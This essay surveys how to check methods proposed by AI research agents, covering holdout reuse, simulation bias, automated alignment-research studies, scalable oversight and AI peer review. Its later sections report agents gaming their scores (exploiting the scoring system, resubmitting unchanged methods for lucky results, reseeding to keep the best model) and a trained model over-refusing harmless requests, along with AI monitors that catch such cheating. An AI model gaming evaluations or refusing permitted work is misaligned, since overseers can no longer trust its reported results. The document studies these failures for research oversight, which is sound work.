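A randomised experiment can also supply the known answer. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used one to test the methods economists applied when they had no experiment. The National Supported Work programme had given job training to a randomly chosen half of its applicants, and comparing them with the other half showed that training raised men's annual earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the experimental control group with people from national surveys and checked whether the usual methods could still find the $886 (Imbens and Xu, 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*).

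LaLonde tried seven regression methods with six comparison groups, and most of the estimates did not come close to the experimental result. Many were large and negative. The survey groups differed greatly from the trainees. Men in the largest group had earned about $14,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in picking the models that came close to the experimental result.

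In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the experimental benchmark was $1,794. They estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being a trainee given their characteristics, and compared trainees only with people who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the benchmark.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with ten modern estimators. With the largest survey group, several estimates were again close to $1,794. They also ran a placebo test, a negative control that uses an outcome from before the treatment. They used each method to estimate the effect of the training on 1975 earnings. The training hadn't started by then, so the true effect was zero, but every method estimated a large loss.

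The close match with the experiment was therefore partly luck. With a different survey group, or with LaLonde's original sample of men, the modern methods also missed the benchmark. Even where the average effect matched, the estimated effects for individual types of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. Reproducing one known average is a fairly weak test of a method. It is weaker still for an AI analyst, because LaLonde's data are public and widely cited, and the model may reproduce the $1,794 from its training data.

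The reviewers of the coding trial could run their own placebo test on the developers' completion times from before the trial, if those are available. AI assistance during the trial can't have changed those times.

### How a method with no advantage can win

The main objection to known-answer tests is that whoever chooses the test data can often determine which method wins. Pawel and colleagues demonstrated this with AINET, a prediction method they invented. AINET is a variant of the elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise. It varies the shrinkage using estimates of each variable's importance from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Pawel and colleagues had no reason to expect this to help, although it sounds sensible.

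They registered a protocol with 128 kinds of simulated dataset and followed it. AINET predicted almost exactly as well as the ordinary elastic net, and no better than plain logistic regression. Then they made three changes, each applied on top of the last:

1. They changed how the simulation generated the data, so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when the data had few events per variable, meaning few patients with the outcome relative to the number of variables.
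2. They dropped the ordinary elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still hardly improved on it. They could defend this by pointing out that the comparison still had a simpler method, a more flexible one and a similar one.
3. They reported only the datasets with few events per variable. The excuse here could be that journals want short papers, or that AINET was meant for such data all along.

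The final comparison correctly shows AINET beating logistic regression on those datasets, but it omits the elastic net, which would also beat logistic regression. A reviewer should therefore check whether the comparison includes the existing method most similar to the new one. For the coding trial, that means testing against an established form of weighted regression as well as the reviewers' plain comparison.

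Pawel and colleagues list other ways to bias a simulation, such as tuning the favoured method while leaving its rivals at their default settings, changing the measure of accuracy, or trying random seeds until one gives a good result. They don't accuse researchers of doing this deliberately. Simulations are easy to rerun, and someone looking for conditions where a method works well will tend to find some. An AI agent can rerun them far more often than a person would.

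### Tests that the proposer doesn't control

As one remedy, Pawel and colleagues recommend registering the simulation protocol in advance, though they admit that a researcher can cheat by writing it after seeing the results. In a clinical trial, the date recruitment began can expose this, but a simulation has no such date.

It is safer for someone other than the proposer to design the test cases and keep them hidden. In the coding trial, the agent would submit its finished code and a description of the data it is meant for, and the reviewers would then write the simulations. Pawel and colleagues cite a study in which one research group simulated the data and another analysed it. They also suggest hiding the names of the methods from whoever analyses the results. A sceptical reviewer can choose cases that any method would fail, so the reviewers could agree with the proposer on the range of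 conditions before seeing how the method performs.

A third approach is to share test cases across a whole field. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes that a field keep one growing collection of simulated datasets, methods and performance measures, instead of having researchers invent a new simulation for each new method. Anyone with a new method would run it on all the existing datasets, and anyone who added a new kind of dataset would run the existing methods on it.

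A prototype for testing methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor significant results, combines simulations from four earlier papers. One recent method, p-uniform*, did well on two of the four sets of simulations but behaved erratically on the other two, apparently because some of the datasets in those two contained few or no non-significant results. A paper that used only the sets where p-uniform* did well would not have revealed the erratic behavior.

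The prototype also showed that all but one of the methods had such high false-positive rates that a reader could learn little from a significant result. Bartoš had co-developed the exception. Bartoš and colleagues disclose this and note that, as they recommend, other researchers designed all the simulated data.

Shared benchmarks have drawbacks for reviewing an agent's proposal. The prototype's datasets are public, so an agent could tune its method to them, and Bartoš and colleagues warn that researchers may do the same to improve their ranking. A benchmark also needs a mature field with several methods to compare, and an unusual problem may not belong to one. A team can use a public benchmark to rule out poor methods with little effort, then test the remaining methods on its own hidden cases.

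### Looking for failure first

A team can have agents look for weak points in an analysis rather than wait for reviewers to find them. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) proposes a "falsification-first standard", under which an agent's main job is to search for ways its claim could fail. Each result would come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Part of their reasoning is that researchers used to skip such checks because they took time away from writing the paper, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily.

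In one example of the danger, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855 respectively. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the first agent reported its estimate per 10 units of vitamin D and the second per single unit. Per unit, the first estimate is −0.0045 points on the depression scale, which lies inside the second agent's interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060. A refuting agent that put both results in the same units would have noticed that the second agent's answer was mainly less precise.

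Fa and Culjak doubt that reanalysing existing data can settle an empirical question. Failed tests rule out a coding agent's faulty code, but an agent that reanalyses one dataset mostly finds more explanations that fit it. They therefore want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between explanations, and they treat anything short of that as a hypothesis.

This worry applies less to a claim about a method, because simulations are experiments on methods and an agent can run many of them. The agent in the coding trial could vary the number of completion times per task, the share of extremely slow tasks and the pattern of AI's effects to find the combination where its intervals contain the true value least often. Pawel and colleagues similarly ask journal reviewers to encourage studying conditions where a method is expected to do badly.

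A search across many settings can make a sound method appear to fail by chance. If an agent tries 200 settings with 1,000 datasets each, and the true coverage is 95% in all of them, the lowest estimate will still be around 93%. The reviewers should rerun the worst settings on newly simulated data before they reject the method. The agent may also choose settings that are easy for its own proposal and miss real failures, so the team should record every setting the agent tried or give the search to someone else.

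### What the test data may lack

A simulation tests a method only under the conditions someone thought to include. If the reviewers simulate fifty completion times per task and the real trial has three, the weighted estimator's standard errors may look fine in every simulation and still be far too small in the trial. So although coverage of 81% under realistic conditions is enough to reject the method's intervals, coverage of 95% under a hundred sets of conditions doesn't rule out poor coverage under others.

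Planting effects in shuffled real data helps because it preserves the real number of tasks and the real slow outliers, but shuffling removes some other features of the data. Suppose developers in the coding trial sometimes abandon a task after the AI misleads them, and abandoned tasks have no completion time. The remaining tasks make AI look faster than it is. Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between using AI and abandoning a task, so the weighted estimator would pass the scrambling test with a false-positive rate of 5%. It would also recover a planted saving of 8%, with intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time, but its answer on the real trial would still be wrong.

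## Fresh data, new settings and automated alignment researchers

Simulated and shuffled data lack some features of real data, so reviewers may also want to test the agent's method on real cases that the agent has never used. They can keep a post-search holdout, which is data that nobody uses until the search for a method has ended. They can also test whether the finished method still gives an improvement on a different task or a larger system.

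### Why a test set stops being a test

A test set is data that analysts set aside to score a method after they have built it. The score is a fair estimate only if the method doesn't depend on the test data. If an agent can submit a method, see the score and use that score to decide what to try next, its later methods depend on the test data, even if the agent never sees the records.

Even without this feedback, the best of many scores is too high, as with the 30 forecasting methods earlier. Suppose an agent has 150 equally good methods, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, roughly what 500 test cases would give. The highest of 150 independent normal draws is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method appears about 2.65 × 2 ≈ 5 points better than it is. With ten times as many methods, the bias would be nearly 7 points. Four times as many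 test cases would halve the bias in either case.

If the methods differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8, and the winner's score is about 7.5 points above the average. Half the variance in scores comes from real differences, so on average half of that lead is real. The agent has probably found a good method, but the score overstates the gain by nearly 4 points.

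Feedback can make the bias much worse. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 variables of pure noise and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both datasets. The analyst then took the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and classified each record by their vote. This classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout.

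A variable that passes the holdout check has an average chance correlation of about 0.0153 with the label in the holdout data. Over 500 variables, these correlations add up to 7.6, while the noise in the vote has a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4. The vote therefore leans towards the right label by 7.6/22.4 = 0.34 standard deviations, which makes it right 63% of the time on that data. If the analyst had instead scored 10,000 useless classifiers, all fixed in advance, and kept the best, that classifier would have scored only about 52%.

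### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst question a holdout many times while revealing very little about it:

1. The analyst develops a method on the training data and submits it.
2. The program compares the method's average score on the training data with its average score on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
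4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In the pure-noise simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the variables carried a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

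The program can catch an overfitted method only a limited number of times, and an agent that keeps submitting such methods will soon use up this budget. As the holdout gets larger, the number of questions can grow exponentially with its size, but the budget can grow only with roughly the square of its size. By the proof's formula, answering 100 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, would take more than a million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation, where 10,000 records were enough. The guarantee also requires independent records from one population, which rules out most economic time series.

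### How much agents overfit in practice

Agents that see only scores seem to overfit much less than the simulated analyst did. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents build models for eight tasks, including predicting income from census records and classifying images. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts per task. Their scores on the reused data stayed close to their scores on a holdout they never queried.

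This may be because the agents compared whole models that differed a lot, instead of accumulating thousands of tiny chance improvements. The test sets were also large, with at least 5,000 cases each. When the researchers replaced the numerical score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", the agents' final models did at least as well on the holdout as before.

The single bit also allows a guarantee. If an agent makes at most 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways the seventh improvement could come about. Each sequence of answers leads to one model, so the researchers need to rule out a large error in only 14 million models, however cleverly the agent uses the feedback. With N possible sequences, n test cases and an accepted failure probability δ, the error is at most

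√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

For 5,000 cases and a 5% chance of failure shared among the seven improvements, this comes to 4.7 points. The calculation assumes that the agent has no other information about the test data, such as from its own training.

Bertran, Roth and Wu also devised a check that suits unfamiliar methods. A program summarises the agent's method in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fresh agent then rebuilds the method from that summary and the training data, with no access to the test set. A summary this short has room for a type of model and a few settings, but not for the answers to thousands of test cases. The fresh agents matched or came close to the original score for 38 of 41 models.

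The researchers then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the test records and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the score at each of these 38 checkpoints, and also at 6 of the other 64. The check therefore caught every case of blatant overfitting, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would catch subtle cases. A failure can also mean the summary left out something important.

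Agents can also do badly because of how their work is scored, which can look like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had agents enter 30 past Kaggle data-science competitions and compared them with the human entrants. When the agents scored their own work, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. When a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden data, and other hidden data decided the final entry, the rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours.

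Choosing the final entry with the reused data gave almost the same result as choosing it with the untouched data, so the agents had hardly overfitted to the reused data. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting for such stalled searches, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues think lucky splits of the data misdirected these ones. They also saw bugs that produced perfect scores, and they don't rule out real overfitting in longer searches.

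### Three forecasting methods on later data

Small datasets leave much more room for overfitting. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (March 2026), Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested agents on a problem with only 65 scored quarters. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. The simple average is hard to beat because estimating a separate weight for each forecaster adds more error than it removes.

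In 2019, Diebold and Shin published a method that drops some forecasters and makes the weights of the rest more equal. It has two settings, and they reported only the values that worked best in hindsight. Shin later asked Claude Code to find a rule for choosing the settings from past data alone. The agent could edit one file, a fixed program scored each version, and a log recorded every attempt.

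Across three separate runs and 661 experiments, the agent drifted from tuning the method to inventing new ones. The instructions were partly to blame. They told the agent not to combine the method with others, but they also encouraged it to combine near-misses and try more radical approaches if it ran out of ideas. The runs ended with these methods:

- Run 1 kept the forecasters that a regression selected under many similar settings. It weighted them by their accuracy in the last two periods, raised to the 14th power, and took roughly the weighted 44th percentile of their forecasts.
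- Run 2 ranked forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median forecast of the best few, and corrected it by 80% of the latest error.
- Run 3 stayed closest to the original method. It chose the settings by how well they forecast one and two periods ahead, then blended in 30% of a second regression.

After the searches ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the three methods on them. The table gives each method's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

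| | Search data, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule from the 2019 paper, by search score | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Runs 1 and 2 still outperformed the simple average, but each kept only about two-fifths of its original advantage. Run 3 lost its advantage entirely.

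The logs did not indicate this outcome. A reviewer who read them would probably have been most suspicious of Run 2, where the agent had moved far from the assignment and claimed to halve the error, or of Run 1, where it had tried powers from 2 to 20 before settling on 14. Run 3 looked the most credible. The logs did show when and how each search departed from its assignment, which the final scores could not show.

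They also supplied earlier versions of each method, which Shin used to find which parts mattered. Without the correction for the latest error, Run 2's ratio on the holdout rose from 0.811 to 0.990, so nearly all its gain came from that step. In Run 3, the second regression had improved the search score, but two earlier versions without it did better on the holdout, at 1.005 and 1.020.

The holdout results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The holdout has 36 quarters, and the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's squared error. The one-sided p-values against the simple average are 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer official figures, the results for Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed, but Run 3 went from 9% worse than the simple average to 4% better. It is therefore safer to call Run 3's improvement unconfirmed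 than to call the method bad.

A team can use such a holdout only once. If the agent had seen these results and revised Run 3, the years 2017 to 2025 would have become part of the search, and the team would have had to wait for new quarters of data to test the revision.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a larger test on a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem was how to train a strong AI model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes. This problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

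The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.75. A method that only matches the weak model scores 0. In this example, each percentage point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05 to the score.

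In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two small open-weight models judge which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared their findings and code, scored 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Most of the ideas were simple, but a few struck the researchers as alien. Their example is a method that keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data, favouring examples that share a label with others the model represents similarly. That method reached 0.75, so reviewers who rejected it on instinct would have missed a large gain.

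But the score of 0.97 came from data that the agents had queried throughout the search. They could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, the numbers that determine the random steps in training. It kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

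Agents also sometimes exploited the scoring system itself, and the researchers disqualified the entries they detected.

### Shortcuts that passed an out-of-distribution test

Wen and colleagues had tried to guard against narrow methods with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. In mathematics, for example, the training problems came from one collection and the test problems from a well-known competition. Some shortcuts worked on both the training and the test data. One agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to always choose it.

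The competition problems were different but had the same pattern, so the test couldn't distinguish the shortcut from a real solution. This method may be a good way to answer such questions, but it ignores the weak teacher, so its score doesn't measure how well a strong model can learn from one. As with the estimator that gave routine tasks too much weight, the agent had answered a different question. The researchers could only discover this by looking at the method, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

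Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of two methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding, with adjusted settings but no changes to the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

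Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak for the method to build on. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences too crudely, and they tested only one method, so this isn't strong evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale.

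They also say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have, but they expect future methods to be much harder to verify.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner built several of these lessons into the design of their August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed 1,601 training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

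Each search used three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed on each one, so a method that failed to improve on even one scored zero. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, with no results. The software froze this description, and an AI monitor checked that it matched the code.

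The researchers then used three kinds of fresh test:

- The first was a hidden benchmark for each failure, with a new subject, scenario or format. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten.
- The second was an audit in which an AI model invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with the trained model. The agents' methods did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation.
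- The third was a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The gains on the hidden benchmark held up there.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit and try on larger models, so it was no longer a clean test of those methods. The audits were still a clean test because nobody had used them to choose anything.

Two further experiments show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and saw scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% and −12% on two others that test for the same failure. The agents had never seen the test questions, so they couldn't have memorised them. Instead, the method was fitted to that benchmark's version of the problem. Three teams working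 on disguised harmful requests, each with a different benchmark, got similar results.

In the audits, the winning methods scored about the same as methods from the middle of the leaderboard. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Luck may have separated the top methods, or the small models may not have been able to get much safer. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

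They also required two groups of agents to propose only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These methods scored as well as or better than the usual ones on the search benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse, a difference the search scores did not predict.

### Gains with a hidden cost

A model can also look safer because it has become less useful. In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The top submission scored 48, but the researchers' software rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 22. The researchers had to measure refusals of harmless requests separately, because a model that refuses more will also look safe in fresh conversations.

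In the main study, the software also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but this check could miss substantial damage. The check used 200 questions on following instructions, so the score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points before the software rejected a method. The reported methods lowered this score for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the training did real damage.

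### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents could do so for up to 48 hours. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards, and there were only about four human ideas for each failure. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of 150 would by chance beat the best of four by about 3 points. They also note that the 28 people may not represent the strongest researchers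 in the field. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

A second AI monitor looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) that it confirmed as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some cases, and the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

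### Which tests exposed which false improvements

In the three cases, a misleading result usually held up on data that resembled the search data and failed when something specific changed:

| Why the gain was misleading | Where it still looked good | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The method may have fitted 65 particular quarters | Search data | Later years of the same series |
| It relied on guesses that were good only for some tasks | Chat and mathematics | A new task, coding |
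| It exploited a pattern in the mathematics data | Out-of-distribution problems | Inspection of the method |
| It had learned one benchmark's version of a failure | The benchmark it was trained to improve | Other benchmarks for the same failure |
| The model refused more requests | The safety audit | A separate count of harmless refusals |
| The agent resubmitted a method until it got lucky | The leaderboard | The agent's records |

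A test that differs more from the original setting can catch more kinds of false improvement, but a failure on it is harder to interpret. The method that made coding worse may still be the right choice for chat. Reviewers should decide beforehand how widely the improvement is supposed to apply. If the agent claims only to forecast euro-area growth better, data from later quarters is a fair test, and a failure on American data would not refute the claim. A claim to reduce deception in general needs to be tested on more than one benchmark.

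In all three cases, the researchers could also measure each method's success directly, because statistical agencies eventually publish growth figures and a benchmark comes with answers or a scoring rule. The coding trial's reviewers can't do this, because nobody ever observes the true effect of AI on completion time. A second trial would give them another estimate from the weighted estimator, but not the correct value to compare it with.

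The reviewers could still check whether the two estimates differ by more than the stated standard errors allow. In the simulations described earlier, the stated standard error was 0.034 and the true one was 0.051. The difference between two estimates would then have a true standard deviation of √2 × 0.051 = 0.072, while the agent's formula would give 0.048. At the 5% level, the reviewers would detect the fault only if the estimates differed by more than 1.96 × 0.048 = 0.094, which would happen in about 19% of single replications.

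A second trial is much better at exposing a result that the agent found by chance after trying many analyses. Suppose AI has no effect and the agent picked the smallest of thirty p-values from the first trial. If the estimator's standard error is correct, rerunning the same estimator on new developers would give a significant result only 5% of the time. But if developers in both trials abandon tasks, as in the earlier example, the two estimates could agree closely and both be wrong.

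## AI help for reviewers and methods people cannot follow

The weighted estimator could pass a scrambling test, a planted-effect test and a second trial even if abandoned tasks distorted its answer, because nobody had thought to test for that distortion. An AI model that read the plan might identify the problem before the reviewers did. But reviewers who can't follow the agent's method may also be unable to tell whether an AI's review of it is right.

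Scalable oversight means techniques that let people judge work they could not judge reliably on their own. Most are designed to replace one hard judgement with several easier ones.

### Ways of making a plan easier to judge

In the simplest technique, critique, an AI reads the agent's code and report and lists possible faults, and the reviewers check each one. "The standard error treats the weights as known" would be a useful criticism of the weighted estimator, because the reviewers could confirm it by simulation even if none of them would have thought of it. Critique does not help them find faults that the AI overlooks.

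In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends the plan and another attacks it in front of a human judge. Each model can press the other on its weakest claim, so the argument should narrow to a point the judge can settle. In the coding trial, the debaters might end up disagreeing about whether the 95% intervals are still reliable with only three completion times per task, and a simulation would settle that. But they might instead disagree about whether routine tasks should get most of the weight, which depends on what the team wanted to know.

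Reviewers can also split the plan into parts and check each one separately. For the weighted estimator, they could ask whether it targets the agreed ratio, whether the code matches the description, whether the standard error is right, whether the simulated data resemble the real data, and whether the log is complete. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out two difficulties. Some parts will still need expert judgement, and someone has to combine the answers. If the reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five parts, the chance that all five are right is 77% if the mistakes are independent. If they don't know how the mistakes are related, they can say only that the chance is between 75% and 95%.

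Developers can train models to produce work that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to check than those from a model trained only to get the right answer, though the model trained for readability was somewhat less accurate. An agent trained like this might choose an estimator its reviewers can check over a slightly more precise one.

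### Whether the help improves people's judgement

The best-known evidence for debate is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But those judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from it. The reviewers of the coding trial have the code and the data but lack experience with the method.

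Newer experiments have tested AI help in real peer review. In one, described in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou and collaborators gave AI assistance on roughly 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received the AI's feedback updated their reviews. Many reviewers therefore found the advice worth using, but this doesn't show whether they caught more errors. The NeurIPS 2026 conference is comparing reviewers who have no AI help, open-ended help or structured help, and senior committee members will rate the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, each reviewer had. This design is better, but it still measures how good a review seems to another expert.

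Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers would give non-experts a task that experts can judge reliably, and measure whether AI help brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'. They list the test as future work and consider it an open question whether splitting up a hard research judgement makes it easier. For now, a review team can't assume that AI help will let its members judge a method beyond their expertise.

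### AI reviews against paid experts

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers is King and Worthington's comparison with human reviewers who had good reason to do well. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give authors detailed feedback before they submit to a journal. The manuscripts had 134 human reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

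Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts under two conditions: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with a purpose-built prompt and web search. King and Worthington used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the reviews so that the judge and the AI reviewer came from different companies. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) lists the seven areas GPT-5.5 considered: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. GPT-5.5 saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times.

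| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall preference | AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, no consistent preference in 2 |
| GPT-5.5's preference within each area | AI review in at least 87% of pairs in every area |
| GPT-5.5's scores from 0 to 10 | AI reviews higher overall and in every area |
| Overall preference of three former journal editors | AI review in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Incorrect claims about the manuscript | AI: 57 of 1,039 (5.5%); human: 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

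The figures in the last row come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). A claim counted as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it.

None of these measures shows how many of a manuscript's real errors each review found. The audit of claims comes closest, but it counts false statements in the reviews, not errors they missed. Suppose an AI reviewer of the coding trial describes the weighting accurately, asks for two sensible robustness checks and doesn't notice that the standard error is too small. Its review would contain no false claims, and an editor might well prefer it to a short human review that mentions only the standard error, even though the short one would be far more useful to the team.

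The former editors don't fill this gap, because they hadn't read the manuscripts. They could judge whether a criticism was clear and specific, but often not whether it was correct. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays the objections that the editors may not have known the papers' fields and that a language model drew up the dimensions of comparison. But some of the more obvious objections fail. The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. In a later check, GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

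King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the results concern feedback to authors, not decisions about what to publish. For an analysis plan, the results suggest that a current model will probably give the team a better list of things to look into than a busy colleague would, but not that a plan is sound just because the AI found nothing wrong with it.

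Other comparisons had similar results. At the AAAI-26 conference, each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review got one clearly labelled AI review as well as its human ones. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI models' criticisms could add to the substantive concerns of human reviewers but did not consistently match them.

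### Tests that fooled AI reviewers

Baumann and colleagues found that an author can raise an AI reviewer's score without doing more research. They had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, using each paper's first AI review as a guide, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The rewrites mostly added hedging words and emphatic words such as "robust", and the few more substantial additions were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. Some of the increase could still be a fair reward for clearer writing.

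A rise of 0.45 points is small, though it could push a borderline paper over a threshold. The scores may not have been very informative anyway. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, compared with 0.49 between different AI reviewers. On 8,015 ICLR papers for which reviewers had submitted both human-written and AI-generated reviews, the human scores also predicted acceptance better. A tool designed for scoring may do better. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) mentions one, calibrated on earlier ICLR reviews, whose scores match a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's would.

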